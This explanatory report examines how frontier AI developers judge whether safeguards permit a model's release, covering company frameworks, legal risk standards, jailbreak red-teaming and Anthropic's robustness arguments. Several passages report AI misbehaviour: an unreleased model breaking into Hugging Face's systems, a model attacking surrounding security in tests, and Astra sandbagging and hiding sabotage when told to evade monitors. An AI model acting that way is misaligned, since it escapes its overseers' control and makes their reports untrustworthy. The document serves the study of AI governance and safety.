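# Judging whether AI safeguards reduce risk enough to permit deployment

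## The decision to release a model and the terms used to describe it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do, like the strongest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before a company releases one, someone has to decide whether the protections against severe harm are good enough. That decision is an adequacy determination, and the written test that the protections must pass is an adequacy standard. AI companies began publishing rules for the decision in September 2023. METR, a research nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, first proposed such policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published them by December 2025. Under most of these policies, the company measures what a model can do, and past a certain level of danger it must either add protections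 or hold the model back.

### Harms and safeguards

The rules cover only very large harms. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no such figure but lists existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples of the harms it covers.

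The main concern about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could supply expertise that attackers lack. OpenAI's lower threshold is met when a model gives someone with basic technical training real help in making a known agent. Anthropic has a further threshold for a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new agent. The concern about cyberattacks is that a model could find unknown flaws in well-defended software and turn them into working attacks without human guidance.

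Loss of control can happen without a malicious user. A misaligned model, one whose aims or behaviour differ from what its developers intended, might itself cause harm, for example by sabotaging the training or safety tests of its successors inside the company that built it. Several companies also track how far AI can automate AI research, because faster research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner.

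A safeguard is any measure that makes a model's misuse or misbehaviour less likely or less harmful. Some safeguards change the model itself. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data or make the model unlearn it afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls both methods capability limitation. Developers can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Other safeguards operate around the model, such as classifiers that scan requests and answers for dangerous content, monitoring that picks out suspicious accounts, and identity checks for users who want sensitive help. Security for the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, is also a safeguard, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any of these surrounding protections.

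OpenAI groups its safeguards against malicious users by which of three claims they support: that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that the company will catch them before the harm grows too large, or that the people with access will not misuse it. These safeguards can partly substitute for one another. For example, a model that does not reliably refuse dangerous requests may still be safe enough if only a few vetted laboratories can use it.

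A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works across most of the harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker needs to find only one. Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, in which people or automated systems try to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic, for example, runs a bounty programme that pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system meant to match everyone in that programme combined.

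Safeguards also cost money, which is one reason companies do not apply all of them to everything. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's newest monitoring adds about 20% to the computing bill of the work it covers. Safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the protections on its Astra model might interrupt such work, even when it is unrelated to cybersecurity.

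### Forms of deployment

"Release" covers several different acts, and a safeguard that is adequate for one may be useless for another.

A company's staff use a model first, often for months before outsiders see it, and the model may write code or run experiments on the company's systems. Misalignment is a greater concern at this stage than misuse by outsiders. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards against misalignment for both external deployment and high-risk internal use, but it requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment.

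A company may next give access to selected partners, such as security firms or trusted testers. It knows who they are and can revoke their access. Google allows itself to skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release of this kind if its internal reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable.

General access opens the model to anyone with an account, through an app or a programming interface. The company still runs the model on its own computers, so it can filter answers, ban users, patch a jailbreak or withdraw the model. Most people mean this form of deployment when they speak of a release, and a company can suspend it on its own. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models so that safety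 measures could keep pace.

Releasing a model's weights lets anyone download the model and run it on their own machines, without the developer's filters and account checks. Users can also train the model to stop refusing requests. Google gives this loss of safeguards as a reason for protecting weights against theft. Developers cannot recall the copies, so they cannot reverse a mistaken release.

### From capability test to decision

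The process usually starts with a capability test, meant to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release. Automated tests come first, with scores set in advance as warning signs. If the results are unclear, human experts carry out slower evaluations.

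Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds for each kind of danger, High and Critical. Safeguards must be in place before deployment for a model that reaches High, and during development for one that reaches Critical. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an earlier warning level for each, so that work on safeguards can begin before a model reaches the main threshold. When deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI's reviewers consider how sound the tests were as well as the scores.

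OpenAI's assessment of Astra, which it released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra, went from possibly Critical to Critical in under a month. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of attacks on known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and while working on it Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so.

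On paper, building and testing safeguards comes next, but in practice the stages overlap. OpenAI had been strengthening Astra's protections for weeks before it settled the threshold question. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers also gave the models very hard tasks in which they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These improvements are large, but they do not settle whether the safeguards are sufficient. Classifiers and monitoring still have to deal with the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse, and the tests used jailbreaks that OpenAI already had, so they do not measure how well Astra would resist new ones.

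The developer then writes a case for release, which centres on residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI's version is a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well each safeguard works, and what the evidence doesn't cover. Google asks for a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, when a model reaches one of its main thresholds. These documents often rely on the language of judgement more than measurement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, rates one form of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely" and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent the catastrophe it might cause.

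Reviewers read the case and make a recommendation. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group can support deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. The company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and released the model on 3 September, but at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The company knew at release that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, as it acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026). When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI weighed this against its finding that Astra was less inclined to break safety restrictions in the first place. Another reviewer could have judged that this lower inclination did not make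 up for the difficulty of monitoring the model.

Monitoring continues after release. New jailbreaks, incidents or unexpected abilities can invalidate the reasoning behind the decision to release a model. Google and OpenAI both provide for reopening the decision when this happens.

### The governing documents

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of three company policies that recur throughout the subject. It dates from 2023, and the current version, 3.4, has been in force since July 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic also dropped an earlier commitment to pause if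 it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, but it did not lower its existing protections. In exchange, it now publishes periodic Risk Reports on its models' risks, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is in its second version, from April 2025. When OpenAI wrote this version, it had no standard for safeguards at the Critical level, and it committed to halt development of any model that reached that level until it had one. In August 2026, when Astra was close to the Critical level, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which also governs Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

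Two public instruments supplement these policies. Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own safety frameworks, which must explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Both instruments leave much of the content to the companies. OpenAI responded to them in May 2026 with a separate Frontier Governance Framework, but says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

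### Why a capability test cannot settle the matter

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can use a model to build a weapon depends on its safeguards and on how its developers test them. A hypothetical case shows how much room for disagreement this leaves.

A company tests a new model on people with no laboratory experience, using a 20-step task that stands in for making a dangerous pathogen. They complete 5 steps without the model and 12 with it. Two reviewers, Ruiz and Okafor, accept the result and agree that the model has crossed the company's threshold. The company adds refusal training and classifiers, and thirty red-teamers spend six weeks attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak. Ruiz would now release the model, but Okafor would not.

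Ruiz and Okafor first disagree about how much the red-teaming shows. Suppose both expect about 20 serious attempts at misuse a year. Ruiz thinks six weeks of red-teaming without a successful attack mean that perhaps one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, or one every fifty years. Okafor estimates one in 20, or one success a year, because real attackers have more than six weeks and can share what they learn. The capability test doesn't help decide which estimate is right, because it measured the model with the safeguards off.

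Okafor and Ruiz might still disagree even if they shared an estimate. If Okafor accepted an estimate of one success in fifty years, Ruiz could call that acceptable because a rival's model already offers the same help behind weaker filters, so this release adds little risk. Okafor could reply that a one-in-fifty chance each year of killing thousands of people is too high whatever the rival does. They would then disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and more red-teaming would not settle that.

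Anyone making an adequacy determination has to address the disagreement between Ruiz and Okafor. They need a standard that specifies whether to count the total risk or only the risk the model adds, and how much of it is too much. They also need to know what evidence can support the claim that safeguards will hold, and how much weight to give six weeks of failed attacks. Someone has to decide between Ruiz and Okafor, and it matters whether that person's bonus depends on the launch date. If Okafor loses, the company can average the two estimates, record the objection and answer it, or forget about it. The company may also have options besides releasing the model or shelving it. Okafor might well agree to give it to a dozen vetted laboratories for three months and review the logs.

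## What "acceptable" and "sufficient" mean in company rules and in law

Ruiz defends the release by pointing to a rival's model, while Okafor answers that the danger is too great whatever the rival does. They are applying different standards, and both could find support in the published rules. None of the frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the EU Code of Practice or California's SB 53 sets a probability of catastrophe above which a release is unacceptable, though that figure would do most to narrow the argument. The companies instead use phrases such as "acceptable level", "sufficiently minimize" and "strong argument".

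### Four ways to measure the risk

Absolute risk is the total risk from a model's deployment, whatever other developers do. Marginal risk is the risk the deployment adds to existing risks, including those from other developers' models. A developer can also weigh the risk against the benefits of release, or show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonable. These approaches can lead to very different conclusions about whether a risk is acceptable.

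Suppose the chance that terrorists kill thousands of people with a pathogen is 1 in 1,000 each year if no model of this kind exists. A company's new model would raise that chance to 3 in 1,000 without safeguards and to 1.3 in 1,000 with them. The safeguards cut the added risk from 2 in 1,000 to 0.3 in 1,000, a reduction of 85%. But if the company's standard allows an increase of no more than 0.1 in 1,000, the release fails, because 0.3 is three times that limit. To pass, the safeguards would have to remove 95% of the added risk.

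Now suppose that a rival has already released a similar model without safeguards, raising the chance to 2.8. Most attackers who want a model's help can already get it, so the company's release raises the chance only to 2.85. That increase of 0.05 is within the same cap of 0.1, so the release passes, even though the company has changed nothing about its model or safeguards and the chance is more than twice what it was after the release that failed. A reviewer who measures absolute risk would still reject the release, because they compare it with a world that has no such models, where it adds 0.3.

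Benefits can change the answer again. If an attack of this kind would kill 10,000 people, an increase of 0.3 in 1,000 adds an average of three deaths a year. A company that expects its model to save a hundred lives a year by speeding up medical research could release it under a risk-benefit standard. But the deaths would come together, in one attack about every 3,300 years, and the victims could be people who never used the model. Anyone who weighs these deaths against the lives saved has to decide whether one catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread over centuries.

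### Reducing risk as far as is reasonable

British safety law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually express the duty as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal interpreted this wording in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, after an unsupported stretch of mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The board argued that shoring up every roadway would cost too much. The court held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may leave the risk in place only if these are grossly disproportionate to it. The employer has to prove this, and must take the precaution if the balance is in doubt.

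If identity checks lowered the chance in the example from 1.3 to 1.1, they would prevent two deaths a year on average. If the company values a life at £2 million, the checks are worth £4 million a year, and under an ordinary cost-benefit test it could refuse to spend £5 million on them. Under ALARP it would have to pay, because £5 million is not grossly disproportionate to £4 million. If a regulator drew the line at ten times the benefit, the company would have to pay for the checks at any cost up to £40 million. After the rival's unguarded release, however, attackers could switch models, so the same checks might lower the chance only from 2.85 to 2.84. The most the company would have to spend would then fall to £2 million.

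ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk, since a very large risk might also be very expensive to reduce. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, proposed limits in 2001 guidance. It would regard the risk from a single major industrial activity as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people were above one in 5,000 a year. The guarded model in the example adds a chance of about one in 3,300 of an attack that kills far more than 50, so it would fail this test regardless of the cost of further safeguards.

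American nuclear law also separates a basic level of safety from further improvements. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must ensure that plants provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. In 1987, in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may do so when it decides whether to demand more. The court added that adequate protection need not mean zero risk. "Adequate" is no more precise than "sufficient", and the commission has never reduced it to a single number. But the commission, not the plant owners, decides what the word means, through detailed regulations and licensing decisions that opponents can challenge in court.

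### What the company frameworks require

| Company | Test | How rivals' models count | How benefits count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Residual risk at an "acceptable level" | One factor in judging misuse | Can justify releasing a model's weights |
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | One of four inputs, and a possible reason for weaker safeguards | Not among the four inputs |
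| Anthropic | A "strong argument", recommended to the whole industry | Can support a decision to go ahead, with extra disclosure | Each Risk Report weighs them against the risk |

Google treats a model that reaches none of its capability thresholds as acceptable without further argument. For a model that could enable serious misuse, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what abilities and safeguards other public models have, and how often and how severely related incidents have happened. It gives no weights for these factors. The effectiveness of safeguards and the scope of deployment bear on absolute risk, while the comparison with other models bears on marginal risk, the risk that deployment adds. Google says its own external deployment probably adds little risk if similarly capable models have few safeguards.

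Scope matters partly because a company can withdraw a model that it hosts itself. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 rules, describes misuse of such models as relatively low-stakes because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before larger misuse occurs. This is more plausible for cyberattacks than for pathogens, because the first successful misuse involving a pathogen could be catastrophic. For the same reason, past incidents are a weak guide to future risk. OpenAI acknowledges that new kinds of risk may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

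For AI systems that could automate AI research or act against their developer's wishes, the factors Google lists are the safeguards, the model's own tendencies and the severity of related events. It does not list rivals' models, which makes sense because a rival's misaligned model does not stop Google's from sabotaging Google's research. For the security of the weights, however, Google can accept protection that matches what other companies give similar models, or decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Those benefits can satisfy only the security half of the test, so the risk from deployment must still be acceptable.

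Google also requires safeguards to be proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation", and concedes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. The proportionality requirement resembles ALARP, but without a presumption in favour of taking a precaution or an upper limit on the risk.

OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which the company announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dates to 2023. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it needed an approach extending beyond the framework. It now requires "stronger evidence" of aligned behaviour throughout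 training, but did not specify how strong that evidence must be. OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify Astra in September. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it described a framework for its new safety documents as work in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described safeguards at each stage from research to release.

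Under that text, OpenAI's internal advisory group considers the model's capability, the ways it could cause severe harm, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. The group must be "confident" that the safeguards suffice before it recommends release, but OpenAI does not specify how confident it must be.

OpenAI can also lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a system with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. In ordinary decisions, where OpenAI is not lowering its requirements, the advisory group can take rivals' deployments into account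 without meeting these conditions.

OpenAI's threshold for dangerous ability in biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's release can affect which safeguards OpenAI considers sufficient, but not whether OpenAI's model counts as High. Anthropic similarly uses the best models of 2023 as the baseline for its novel weapons threshold.

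Anthropic once held itself to a stricter rule. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, it described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". This absolute standard applied whether or not other developers did the same. In version 3.4, the nearest equivalent is a recommendation to the whole industry. When a model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing its weights.

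Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee that it will. Its own, more concrete plan is to keep its filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the system it built to block dangerous requests and answers, and to maintain access controls and continue testing for jailbreaks. The recommended argument must cover stronger attackers as models improve. It must address well-funded teams if a model could help design novel weapons. If a model could automate AI research, the argument must also address state-backed users and the company's own insiders, including the chief executive.

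"Significantly more likely" implies a comparison, but the recommendation does not specify whether the baseline is a world without such models or the current world, which includes rivals' models. The first reading better fits the recommendations' purpose of keeping risk low across the industry. Anthropic's Risk Reports separate the two measures more clearly. For each threat, the company must analyse the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards, and it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks overall. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the board must approve the report.

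### The EU Code and SB 53

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must decide whether each systemic risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and may proceed only if they are. The companies write the criteria themselves, but the Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty in the risk assessment and in the effectiveness of safeguards. In the invented example, a company might cap the increase at 0.4 and estimate it at 0.3. The release would pass on the estimate alone, but fail if the company allowed for an error of 0.2.

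OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies these requirements. Its example of a safety margin is treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold when OpenAI cannot rule that out. This leads the company to add protections earlier, but it concerns the model's capabilities and does not specify how much risk may remain afterwards. To judge the remaining risk, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm and whether the safeguards are proportionate to it. The company also records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification.

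SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write for themselves, but it sets no test of its own for what is acceptable. The frameworks must describe how developers review the adequacy of their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. A developer can therefore comply by meeting a lax standard it set itself, and companies have a reason not to promise too much because falling short of a stricter standard would break the law.

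California's SB 53 does define the harm as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so a risk too small for that framework can still fall under SB 53. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source such as a textbook, but not if the only other source is a rival's foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that the law regulates.

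### The circularity objection

Sufficiently minimising a risk here means reducing it enough for release. If the people who approve a release also decide what is enough, every release they approve meets the standard. OpenAI's rules for complying with the law have the same problem, because they bar deployment of a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk".

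AI Lab Watch called the standard for High capability "super vague" and found it very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. OpenAI requires its staff to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. This could keep the standard from being circular if they set the threshold before testing and published it. But the framework contains no such figures, so readers cannot tell from it what score in the jailbreak tests would have stopped the release of Astra.

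The main argument for flexible wording is that fixed lists become outdated. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, specified details such as using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities and leaving a sixfold buffer before a danger threshold. A year later, Anthropic replaced these details with general requirements because new research can make particular methods obsolete. It revised its definition of automated research twice in 2026, in April and July, and now calls lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Google may likewise wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific safeguards, based on the threats at that time.

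This is a good argument against prescribing the controls, but a company could still prescribe the result. It could cap the added risk at 0.1 in 1,000 and let its engineers choose how to stay under it. Measuring the risk is the harder problem. Ruiz and Okafor looked at the same six weeks of red-teaming and gave estimates that differed by a factor of fifty, and probably no current test could distinguish an increase of 0.1 in 1,000 from one of 0.3 in 1,000. Ruiz and Okafor would still disagree under a numerical cap, but they would have to disagree about the estimate, and outsiders could see which estimate the company used.

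A list also makes it easier to see when a company weakens its requirements. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first put that standard into effect. It argued that the relevant threat involved large numbers of users with unguarded access, which was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak than from stolen weights. Anyone can find this change in the policy's changelog. But if Anthropic's staff gradually came to accept weaker arguments as "strong", the text of the policy would stay the same.

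Rules can also be precise without a risk estimate if they specify what to do in case of doubt. When OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's release standard also starts from the need for confidence in the safeguards, but it does not specify as clearly when a lack of confidence stops a launch.

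Anthropic accepts that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. That would bring AI closer to American nuclear regulation, where vague legal wording matters less because someone other than the operator interprets it.

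### The objection to marginal reasoning

A marginal standard lets each developer excuse its own model by citing the risk from other developers' models. Suppose two companies have released equally capable models without safeguards, and either model alone would keep the yearly chance of an attack at 2.8 in 1,000. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would barely help. But if both withdrew, the chance would fall to 1.0 in 1,000. The two models together therefore add at least 1.8 in 1,000, and a marginal standard attributes almost none of that increase to either company.

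Small increases can also accumulate. If ten companies release models one after another and each adds 0.09, every release stays under a cap of 0.1, but the chance rises from 1.0 to 1.9 because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A fixed baseline or a cap on the total would prevent this. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer helps only a little, because a company can keep that promise by being slightly more protective than a very careless rival. Google's option of matching other companies' security is similarly weak if the whole industry's security is poor.

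Anthropic answers that one developer holding back may not lower the total risk. In the example, holding the model back leaves the chance at 2.8 instead of 2.85, a difference of less than 2%. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It gave this collective action problem as its reason for separating its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, although it said the situation had not yet arisen. Google makes the related point that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

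The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the rival's model being as capable and as easy to obtain. The company with the most capable model has no such rival. The calculation also assumes that the company's choice won't change what rivals do, but a pause might influence competitors or prompt governments to act. Even where the argument justifies releasing a model, it does not justify weak safeguards, because a company can release a model and still protect it well.

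GovAI feared that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures, but it concluded that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. This is a fair defence of admitting that a promise has become unrealistic, but it does not settle what should replace the promise.

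As a partial replacement, Anthropic makes commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. Comparison with competitors can therefore raise the standard as well as lower it. However, both commitments require evidence about models that competitors may not have released, and Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether they apply.

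## What it takes for safeguards to be robust to persistent attempts

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a model's safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability" if the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This requirement, which sounds stricter than "acceptable" or "sufficient", was the core of the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards matched to a level of danger. Anthropic introduced the wording in version 2.0 of the policy and kept it in versions 2.1 and 2.2. It first applied the standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, and published most of its reasoning.

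### The seven criteria

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists seven things the company had to show before it could call its safeguards robust.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | What it offered in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It has mapped well enough how an attacker could cause a catastrophe with the model, and will revise the map | Advice from outside specialists and an industry workshop; the details stayed internal |
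| Defence in depth | Each layer of protection can catch misuse that got past the one before | Refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, and slower monitoring afterwards |
| Red-teaming | Attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe | Large human tests of earlier classifiers; automated tests and smaller human tests of the release version |
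| Rapid remediation | It will find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully help an attacker | A way to retrain classifiers within hours |
| Monitoring | It has stated in advance what evidence would show that risk is within the accepted range, and will check regularly | A list of developments to watch, and a review at least once a year |
| Trusted users | It has rules for who may use the model with weaker safeguards, and other controls give equal assurance | Manual vetting, security requirements and monitoring of these customers |
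| Third-party environments | The other criteria still hold when a partner hosts the model | Internal documents that it did not publish |

Anthropic deliberately did not set a number of hours, a level of access or a pass mark for its red-teaming criterion. It explained in a footnote that a sensible pass mark depends on how good the monitoring is and how fast the company can respond. For example, a filter that people can break in a day may be more tolerable than one that takes a month to break, if staff would notice and repair the first break within an hour but would never notice the second. Anthropic also warned that a model might never pass if the company released its weights or let untrusted users fine-tune it without moderation.

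### How Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 passed

The standard applied to models that had reached the weapons threshold and to those, including Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic could not rule this out. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic conceded that it could not set a numerical target because no solid real-world statistics exist on AI-assisted weapons attacks. It interpreted "robust" as requiring it to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals obtain and use these weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in their way.

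Anthropic rejected stricter interpretations of the standard that would require it to block even unlikely routes to harm or make its safeguards 100% effective. It pointed out that the policy's criteria for monitoring and remediation allow for defences that sometimes fail. When it wrote the standard, universal jailbreaks were easy to find and almost anyone could use them. It aimed to change that, and believed it had.

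Anthropic's argument depends on the assumption that the attacker is a non-expert who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that yields one bad answer would not be enough. Anthropic worried most about a universal jailbreak that anyone could find with an internet search. It expected effective jailbreaks of this kind to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

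That could still mean 37 to 73 days a year. But an attacker who needed help on 30 separate days would have to wait roughly 150 to 300 days, and would probably have to switch jailbreaks several times. The protection is much weaker against someone who can save up their questions for a single day when a jailbreak works. Anthropic acknowledged that a short session might be enough to produce a useful plan, which the attacker could then follow without the model. It judged this less likely and provisionally left it out of its main analysis. Leaving it out becomes harder to defend as models improve, since they can fit more of the work into one session.

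The company thought an attacker was unlikely to find or buy a secret jailbreak, abuse a trusted customer's access, or steal the weights. For example, a jailbreak would stay secret only until someone looking for jailbreaks to report or post online found it too.

Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make a model less useful. It asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet search group. The unguarded model group did significantly better than both, so the trial was large enough to detect the help an unguarded model gives. However, the trial tested only one jailbreak, and the group using it received an extra day because of technical problems at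 the start. Anthropic warned against assuming that all jailbreaks degrade a model's answers this much.

The evidence was weakest on red-teaming. People had spent thousands of hours attacking earlier classifiers, but the ones Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic admitted that these changes might have made them less robust. To test this, it replayed attacks saved from earlier testing. The old system blocked 93.1% of them and the release candidate blocked 98.3%. This is encouraging, but replaying saved attacks doesn't test how well the new classifiers withstand people who adapt their attacks to them.

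### Whose attempts, and at what

"Persistent attempts" could mean a student spending an evening trying prompts from a forum, or a government laboratory working for a year with a large budget. To test safeguards against such attempts, evaluators have to specify the attacker's skill, time, money and access, the help the attacker wants, and how much of it they must get before the safeguards count as broken. Published tests differ on each of these, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results.

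The result of Anthropic's public challenge depends on how success is defined. The company asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by an early version of its classifiers. At least 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight. If one answer counts as a failure of the safeguards, hundreds of people broke them, but only four did under Anthropic's definition, which requires help across a whole task.

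Anthropic estimated that those four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The answers they obtained earned about 70% as many points for detail as an unguarded model's answers. Anthropic noted that the contestants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed, so the difference partly reflects the rules of the challenge. On one of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unguarded model's.

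In an earlier study, Anthropic invited 405 red-teamers to attack a previous version. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak that produced answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's on most questions. The two studies used different classifiers and pass marks, so they do not show whether the defences had become weaker.

Two outside tests of Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, also differ on what counts as success. Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Franco counted an attempt as a jailbreak if at least two of three judge models confirmed it, so an attack had to work on only one request to count as a success.

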